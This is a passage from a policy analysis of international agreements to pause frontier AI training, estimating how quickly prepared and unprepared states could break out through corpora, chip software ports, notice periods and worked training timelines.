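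Employment records could show whether a state still has an experienced training team, which chip monitoring cannot. If the engineers who trained LongCat-2.0 or the TeleChat models were still working together, their state would be much readier to break out than one whose engineers had moved to other fields. But a company that runs existing models for customers would have good reasons to employ the same people, so keeping the team together would be only weak evidence that the state planned to leave the agreement.

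Whistleblowers are less useful for detecting preparation than for detecting violations. The draft protects people who report actual, attempted or planned violations, but an engineer who writes a lawful kernel may not know of any plan to break the agreement. Baker and colleagues write that the value of whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and that the value of interviews depends on how well people can lie.

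A party that suspected preparation could request a challenge inspection, and the inspected state would have to grant access within 24 hours. The draft allows up to 20 of these inspections a year in each country, but each needs consensus on an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites.

### Notice periods and expiry

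A state could also leave the agreement lawfully. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the state must give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. It would keep its corpus, software and engineers, but would have little computing hardware. A state that planned to use those clusters would have to break this rule, so it would have no reason to give notice.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a notice period of only four months, so that members can respond if a state outside the agreement starts catching up. That is shorter than about 70% of the notice periods in a sample of 86 treaties. A planned gigawatt-scale data centre takes at least 12 months to build, though the fastest frontier facility so far took about four.

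The notice period would be almost exactly as long as the 120-day software port in the first section's illustrative schedule. Unless the agreement restricted preparation as well as training, an unprepared state could announce its exit, finish its corpus and port during the notice period, and start pretraining on the day it became free to do so. The notice would still warn others, but the port would no longer delay the state.

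A fixed end date could lead all developers to prepare to expand at the same time. Finke writes that developers who were confident that an agreement would not be renewed could spend its last months doing so. The parties might have to change the limits to cover this preparation, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. The end date would also give companies and others an occasion to lobby against renewal.

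Finke still recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for safe development, and imagines the parties raising the limit in steps. Raising it in steps would help with scale, because teams could test their software on somewhat larger runs while inspectors watched. It would do little about corpora or RL environments, which developers could prepare for the highest limit they expected. To enforce a rule against that, inspectors would have to judge why someone was collecting data, which they cannot learn from monitoring chips.

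### Idle chips and banned methods

In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought objects that a pause can make a later breakout faster. Plan A holds back AI software from about 2030 but lets the number of chips keep growing. Davidson calculates that total computing power would be about 100 times larger by 2033 and 10,000 times larger by 2040.

He is mainly concerned with an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and so speed up their own improvement. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes this about five times faster. The explosion would be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. Progress that would have taken a year would then take about two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second.

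Software would accumulate too. Under Plan A, companies publish new algorithms and an international body decides which ones are too dangerous to use. Davidson thinks a state that broke the agreement could adopt all the banned algorithms almost immediately.

The port evidence suggests this would take longer. A published algorithm still needs kernels, and porting an unfamiliar model design to Ascend chips can take months. Extra chips also do not shorten some steps. One reader pointed out in a reply to the LessWrong copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that if an experiment takes a week to show a result, extra chips do not make the first result arrive sooner.

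Even so, the objection is strong for a prepared state. With 100 times as many chips, the 165-day example run would take less than two days. Post-training would take up most of the remaining time, because the state could already have done much of the preparation.

Plan A relies on deterrence to cover this. The United States and China would each place their data centres where the other could destroy them. Davidson doubts that either side would detect a violation within days, destroy the chips quickly enough, or accept the loss of its own data centres in return. He leans towards starting with the opposite policy of adding no more chips and letting software improve slowly, although software leaks more easily to covert projects and may produce AI that is harder to control. The MIRI draft goes partway towards halting chip growth by letting the parties cap chip production, so that they can replace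 old chips without building up a large stock.

### How fast readiness decays

A state that prepared before a long pause can also lose some of that preparation over time, because experienced staff leave and chips wear out. Scher and colleagues put the working life of an AI chip at only a few years, so a state might replace its fleet two or three times in a decade and have to port its software again each time the chip design changed. Their draft agreement would partly prevent this, and its restrictions on designing better chips would also make replacements more likely to run the old software well.

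No one has directly measured how quickly a team forgets how to train large models, but other fields give some indication. The best-known case is Fogbank, a classified material in the American W76 nuclear warhead. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the weapons agency had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left. Relearning the process cost about $69 million and delayed the warhead's refurbishment by about a year. Los Alamos National Laboratory later found that the new process removed an impurity that the old one had depended on without anyone realising it.

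Lanier Benkard's 2000 study of Lockheed's TriStar airliner estimated that the company lost roughly 40% of its accumulated production experience each year. At that rate, 22% would remain after three years and 8% after five. TriStar assembly relied on manual skill and had high staff turnover, so the figure is probably too high for a software team that keeps its code and notes. It may be more accurate for the ability to diagnose a stalled run on tens of thousands of chips, which engineers learn mostly by doing it.

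Code keeps working only if someone also keeps everything it depends on. In a 2019 study, João Felipe Pimentel and colleagues tried to re-run more than 800,000 programming notebooks from GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Only about 24% ran without errors, and 4% gave the original results. Many failed because libraries were missing. A state could avoid this by storing complete copies of its software, along with a few of the chips it runs on.

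The corpus and stored weights would therefore survive a ten-year pause best, followed by the software, while experience with very large runs would fade fastest. Permitted work would slow these losses, since companies would still write kernels to run existing models and teams could still train below the cap. AI systems that write and debug code might also replace some of the lost skill. An agreement could speed up the loss of skill by dispersing the experts. Scher and colleagues point to a centre founded in 1994 that paid former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful research.

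### Whether estimators should count preparation time

Anyone who estimates breakout time has to decide how to count preparation that a state may already have finished. They can count it as zero time because nobody can verify that it remains undone, or count it in full because the work takes time and some states will not have done it.

In the first section's illustrative schedule, a state with 100,000 H100e needs 345 days if it is unprepared and 225 if it is fully prepared. Suppose the other parties need 300 days to respond. If they assume the state still has to prepare when it has already done so, they will be 75 days late. Their overestimate grows with the size of the fleet, from 120 days with 100,000 H100e to 167 days with 500,000, where an unprepared state needs 260 days and a prepared one 93.

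Counting zero days for preparation has a different drawback. To get 300 days from the schedule of a fully prepared state, the parties would have to stretch pretraining to 240 days by cutting the fleet to about 69,000 H100e. If the state had prepared nothing, this would unnecessarily remove almost a third of its computing power, along with the medical, scientific and commercial work it could have done. Counting zero can also make measures that slow preparation, such as research restrictions, look worthless, because they do not change the estimate.

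Whether to count preparation time or assume it is zero depends on how likely the state is to have already prepared and how much worse it is to respond late than to hold too few chips. If responding late is ten times as bad, assuming zero is better whenever the chance that the state has prepared is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. For a country with leading AI companies, the chance is far higher, because ordinary commercial work does most of the preparation. Counting preparation time would also reward a state for appearing unprepared.

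Parties should therefore count zero preparation time when they set chip limits and response plans for such countries. Counting some time is easier to defend for a state that has never completed a large training run, because employment records and its published models give some evidence of inexperience. Even then, the estimate should be a range that starts near zero, since the state could hire an experienced team. Estimates that include preparation time are more useful for deciding which countries need the most inspectors, because a mistake there does less harm.

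## Worked timelines for prepared and unprepared states

How many days preparation saves depends on the size of the state's fleet and how well its software runs. The timelines below follow three states that each decide on day 0 to train a model with 5×10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100e. The prepared state already has a corpus, a tested port and post-training tools. Another state has the same corpus and tools but has never tried its port on the whole fleet. The unprepared state has neither a corpus nor a port.

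### Inputs

The timelines assume that all three states have their chips powered, connected and free for use on day 0, and this assumption matters a lot. By Epoch AI's figures for servers and cooling, 100,000 H100s need about 140 megawatts. xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, but Epoch AI notes that developers usually consider 16 months very impressive for a similar project. If the chips were in storage or scattered among small sites, even the unprepared state could do most of its preparatory work while builders finished the data centre.

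| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the run | 5×10^26 FLOP | Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest run it knows of |
| Fleet | 100,000 H100e at 10^15 FLOP per second each | Assumption |
| Utilisation with a proven port | 35% | Assumption; a Shenzhen team reached 34% on about 1,000 Ascend chips |
| Utilisation with an unproven port | 25% | Guess |
| Checking chips and loading the corpus | 7 days | Guess |
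| Shakedown run | 30 days | Guess |
| Corpus from nothing | 90 days | Middle of the earlier estimate of two to four months |
| Port from nothing | 120 days | Guess, within the one to six months that engineers report |
| RL environments from nothing | 140 days | 200 specialists writing 10,000 tasks |
| Post-training | 21 days | Middle of the earlier estimate of two to four weeks |
| Evaluation | 7 days | Guess |

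The shakedown time is the least well supported of these inputs. Epoch AI lists scaling experiments and "derisking runs" among the steps that must happen in sequence, and suggests that they help explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected, but it does not say how long they last.

The 35% utilisation is an average over the whole calendar length of the run. *MoFa* (2025), which describes a way to predict training speed, divides that length into effective training, start-up, recovery from faults and saving checkpoints.

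### Three calendars

| Step | Prepared | Port unproven | Unprepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Ready | Ready | Days 0–90 |
| Port | Ready | Written but unproven | Days 0–120 |
| Checking chips and loading the corpus | Days 0–7 | Days 0–7 | Alongside the port |
| Shakedown run | None | Days 7–37 | Days 120–150 |
| Pretraining | Days 7–172 | Days 37–268 | Days 150–381 |
| Post-training | Days 172–193 | Days 268–289 | Days 381–402 |
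| Evaluation | Days 193–200 | Days 289–296 | Days 402–409 |

The prepared state's engineers spend the first week copying the corpus to storage near the chips and replacing chips that produce wrong results in test calculations. Pretraining starts on day 7 and passes the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP about eight hours later. The run passes the estimated training compute of GPT-4 on day 14, Llama 3.1-405B on day 20 and Grok 3 on day 123. Over the last month, some engineers rehearse post-training on late checkpoints. The finished model is ready on day 200.

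A state that feared an attack or sanctions could stop pretraining earlier. Many developers shrink the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, towards a planned end date, so a model that stops early misses the final small adjustments. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes six open models from a university in Abu Dhabi, reports that for five of them the developers kept the learning rate constant to the end and then averaged the last few checkpoints. A state that did the same could decide late when to stop. If it stopped on day 123, it could have a post-trained model by day 151, trained with as much computation as Grok 3.

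After the first week, the state with an unproven port spends a month on a shakedown of the whole fleet. At 25% utilisation the shakedown passes 10^24 FLOP in 11 hours, so the state breaks the cap before the real run begins. Pretraining then takes 231 days instead of 165, and the model is ready on day 296. That is 96 days later than in the prepared state, with 30 days due to the shakedown and 66 to slower training. Post-training might also slow down, adding about eight days if it slowed in the same proportion.

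In the unprepared state, separate teams start the corpus and the port on day 0. They finish the corpus on day 90 and the port on day 120, so only the port delays the run. The RL environments take 140 days but have 241 days of slack. The model is ready on day 409.

If the state chose a design that others had already moved to its chips, such as one of DeepSeek's, the port would take perhaps a month. Preparing the corpus would then take longer than the port. Engineers could do the shakedown runs on public text, but pretraining would have to wait for the corpus until day 90, and the model would be ready on day 349. If the state also accepted a corpus assembled from public collections in three weeks, the model would be ready on day 319.

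Other governments might not learn of the decision on day 0. The unprepared state breaks no rule in the MIRI draft until its shakedown starts on day 120. From its first forbidden computation, it needs 289 days to finish the model, the same as the state with an unproven port, while the prepared state needs 193. The 120 days of porting help the other parties only if they learn of the decision by some means other than detecting a violation.

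### Starting from an open-weight model

A state that starts from a downloaded model can replace the long run with a much shorter one. If it adds 3.3×10^25 FLOP, the amount estimated earlier for Cursor's Composer 2.5, the fleet needs 11 days at 35% utilisation or 15 days at 25%. Keeping the other steps at the lengths given above probably overstates the total, because some of Cursor's computation was itself post-training.

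| State | Days to a finished model, starting from nothing | Days, starting from open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared | 200 | 46 |
| Port unproven | 296 | 80 |
| Unprepared | 409 | 193 |

The 46 days are plausible, since Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 53 days after its previous model, which had the same base. But Z.ai may have started work before that earlier release.

A 30-day shakedown makes little sense before 15 days of training, so the prepared state could skip it and finish on day 50 if the port worked. The unprepared state would still spend 120 days on the port, or about a month if it downloaded a model that already trains on its chips. Downloading the model would save only 25 days overall, because post-training would then have to wait until day 140 for the RL environments. The model would be ready on day 168, with or without a shakedown. The result could be a strong coding or hacking model,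 but not a substitute for a new model trained with 5×10^26 FLOP.

### Tuning first or starting first

On 100,000 H100e, the example run takes 57.9 days divided by utilisation. Raising utilisation from 25% to 35% saves 57.9/0.25 − 57.9/0.35, or about 66 days. If engineers delay the start by more than 66 days to achieve this, the model is finished later than if they had started with the slow port.

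| Plan, counted from the day the port works correctly | Pretraining ends on day |
|---|---|
| Start at once and stay at 25% | 231 |
| Tune for 30 days, then run at 35% | 195 |
| Tune for 66 days, then run at 35% | 231 |
| Tune for 90 days, then run at 35% | 255 |
| Start at once at 25% and reach 35% after 30 days | 174 |

Tuning during the run is faster than tuning before it because the fleet keeps training in the meantime. In 30 days at 25%, the fleet does about as much work as in 21 days at 35%, so the month of tuning delays the state by about 9 days instead of 30.

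Later improvements also save less time. Going from 15% to 25% saves 154 days, from 25% to 35% saves 66, and from 35% to 45% saves 37. A state with a very slow port might reasonably wait a month or two, but one already at 35% has little reason to. The saving also shrinks as the fleet grows. With 1,000,000 H100e, going from 25% to 35% saves under a week.

Starting the real run at once could waste time if the port has an error that corrupts the model. Suppose there is a 20% chance of such an error, and engineers would notice it after 40 days and have to begin again. Starting at once would then lose 8 days on average, while a 30-day shakedown would delay the run by 30 days and could still miss the error. The shakedown is worthwhile only if the chance of an error times the days lost exceeds the shakedown's length. A state in a hurry would therefore probably treat the first weeks of the real run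 as the shakedown and keep the result if nothing went badly wrong.

If that worked, and engineers reached 35% within 30 days, the state with an unproven port would finish on day 209, only nine days after the prepared state. That assumption is generous, because some changes require tests on the whole fleet, which interrupt the run, and DeepSeek never completed its run on Ascend. An unproven port could delay a state by anything from about a week to many months, and other governments could not know in advance how long the delay would be.

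### More chips

More chips shorten pretraining but not the other steps. The next table changes only the size of the fleet and assumes that doubling the number of chips halves pretraining time.

| H100e | Pretraining at 35% | Prepared | Port unproven | Unprepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 331 days | 366 | 528 | 641 |
| 100,000 | 165 days | 200 | 296 | 409 |
| 500,000 | 33 days | 68 | 111 | 224 |
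| 1,000,000 | 17 days | 52 | 88 | 201 |

With 50,000 H100e, pretraining takes 90% of the prepared state's schedule. With 1,000,000 it takes a third, and doubling that fleet would save only eight days. The unprepared state gains less from more chips because, even with 1,000,000 H100e, 150 of its 201 days pass before pretraining starts. The larger fleet also cuts the slack on its RL environments from 241 days to 33, so a slow start on hiring specialists could delay the model.

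More chips can shorten post-training to some extent. The K2-Horizon team used RL to train five separate copies of its largest model at the same time, each in a different area, such as search or scientific reasoning. It then combined their weights in a few minutes, keeping most of each copy's gains. A large fleet of chips could divide the work this way, but each copy would still have to do its updates in order.

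The assumption about speed is optimistic, partly because of the size of the batch, the text that the model processes between updates. If each update takes 30 seconds on 100,000 chips, the run makes about 476,000 updates, each on about 174 million tokens. With ten times as many chips, engineers could keep the batch the same and finish each update in 3 seconds, but the chips would spend a larger share of the time exchanging results. Or they could make the batch ten times larger and do a tenth as many updates. However, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* explains that beyond a "critical batch size" the model learns less from each extra token.

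The same analysis describes a latency wall, a limit set by the minimum time each pass through the model takes. It puts that limit at about 3×10^30 FLOP at least, thousands of times the compute of the example run. Latency would therefore be a smaller problem here than batch size.

At the rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a failure would interrupt a training run on a million chips about every three minutes. If restarting took five minutes, the run would hardly progress, so the state would need software that keeps training going when machines fail. No developer has publicly shown such software working on a million chips.

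A million chips would also need more than a gigawatt of power. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes data centres of that size as multi-year projects and gives four to five years for Meta's Hyperion site. A state with that many chips might have to spread them over several sites connected by slower links.

The fleet would grow during a long pause, so these effects would build up. If computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, 100,000 H100e would become 1.6 million after two years. With perfect scaling, the prepared state's schedule would fall from 200 days to 45 and the unprepared state's from 409 to 193. Gan's catch-up time roughly halves over the same period. It includes research as well as training, and in Gan's calibration quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles research speed.

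The prepared state's 200 days are about 6.6 months. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, the two countries would not keep an agreement if the window were shorter than 6.89 months, so 200 days is already too short.

### Observed lengths of training runs

Developers have trained models of very different sizes in similar amounts of time. The FLOP and days in the table come from Epoch AI's list of notable models. The last column gives the number of H100e that would have finished each run in the same time at 35% utilisation.

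| Model | FLOP | Days | Equivalent fleet (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-Σ (Huawei) | 4.7×10^23 | 100 | 160 |
| Falcon-180B | 3.8×10^24 | 180 | 700 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1×10^25 | 95 | 7,300 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8×10^25 | 89 | 14,100 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0×10^25 | 100 | 16,500 |
| Grok 3 | 3.5×10^26 | 90 | 129,000 |

Training Grok 3 took about 740 times as much computation as training PanGu-Σ, and slightly less time. This suggests that developers settle on a run of about three months and then find enough chips for it. A state breaking out cannot quickly add to its stock of chips, so the chips it already has determine how long the run takes.

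At Grok 3's average speed, the example run would take 129 days, so 165 days is realistic for a fleet of about this size. Among the language models on the list, only Falcon-180B took longer than 165 days, and none took as long as 231. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that a run of 10^27 FLOP needs at least 200,000 GPUs. If those are H100s at 35% utilisation, that run would also take 165 days.

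Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 40% a year since 2020. It argues against runs longer than about nine months, because a developer that waits for better chips and methods may achieve more with a later, shorter run.

Suppose a developer needs a model T years from now, waits w years and trains for the remaining T − w. If methods and chips together improve at a rate g, the effective computation is proportional to e^(gw) × (T − w), which is greatest when the run lasts 1/g years. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, so g is ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40. The longest sensible run is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Uncertainty in the trends gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

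That limit is looser for a state breaking out, because it uses chips it already holds. Counting only gains from methods, the limit is 10.9 months. If research restrictions had slowed those gains to 1.5-fold a year, the limit would be about two and a half years, and even the 331-day run on 50,000 H100e could be worth starting.

### Published project schedules

Complete schedules exist mainly for smaller models, and they suggest that the pretraining times above are somewhat optimistic. Ettinger and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter base model on 5.5 trillion tokens in about 9.5 days on 512 H100s and another 35 days on 1,024, including time lost to crashes. The FLOP formula gives an average utilisation of about 30% for this run. A shorter stage on selected text took about 1.5 days, and another on long documents took about one day.

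*Apertus* (2025) gives more detail on the overheads of training an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters. The main run used about 6 million GPU-hours, or 61 days on 4,096 chips, excluding failures, downtime and early problems with speed. The developers estimate that a realistic run would take about 90 days once the production environment is working, which is almost 50% longer. If the 35% in the example covered only the hours in which the chips were training, the same overheads would lengthen the 165 days to about 244, and the prepared state would finish on day 279 instead of day 200.

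The schedules also support the assumption that post-training time does not shrink with the size of the job. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a small model that took 23 days of pretraining on up to 512 older Nvidia chips, at an average utilisation of 21%, then 7 days of further training and about 10 of post-training. Post-training used under 2% of the GPU-hours but took a quarter of the time, partly because the team gave it few chips.

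The K2-Horizon team took 13.3 days to post-train its 375-billion-parameter model and 14.1 days to post-train a 7-billion-parameter one. Those figures exclude the gaps between stages, when engineers were preparing data, running small trials or waiting for chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications, so some of the time between stages is part of the work. With the gaps included, 21 days for post-training and 7 for evaluation look reasonable for an experienced team but short for an inexperienced one.
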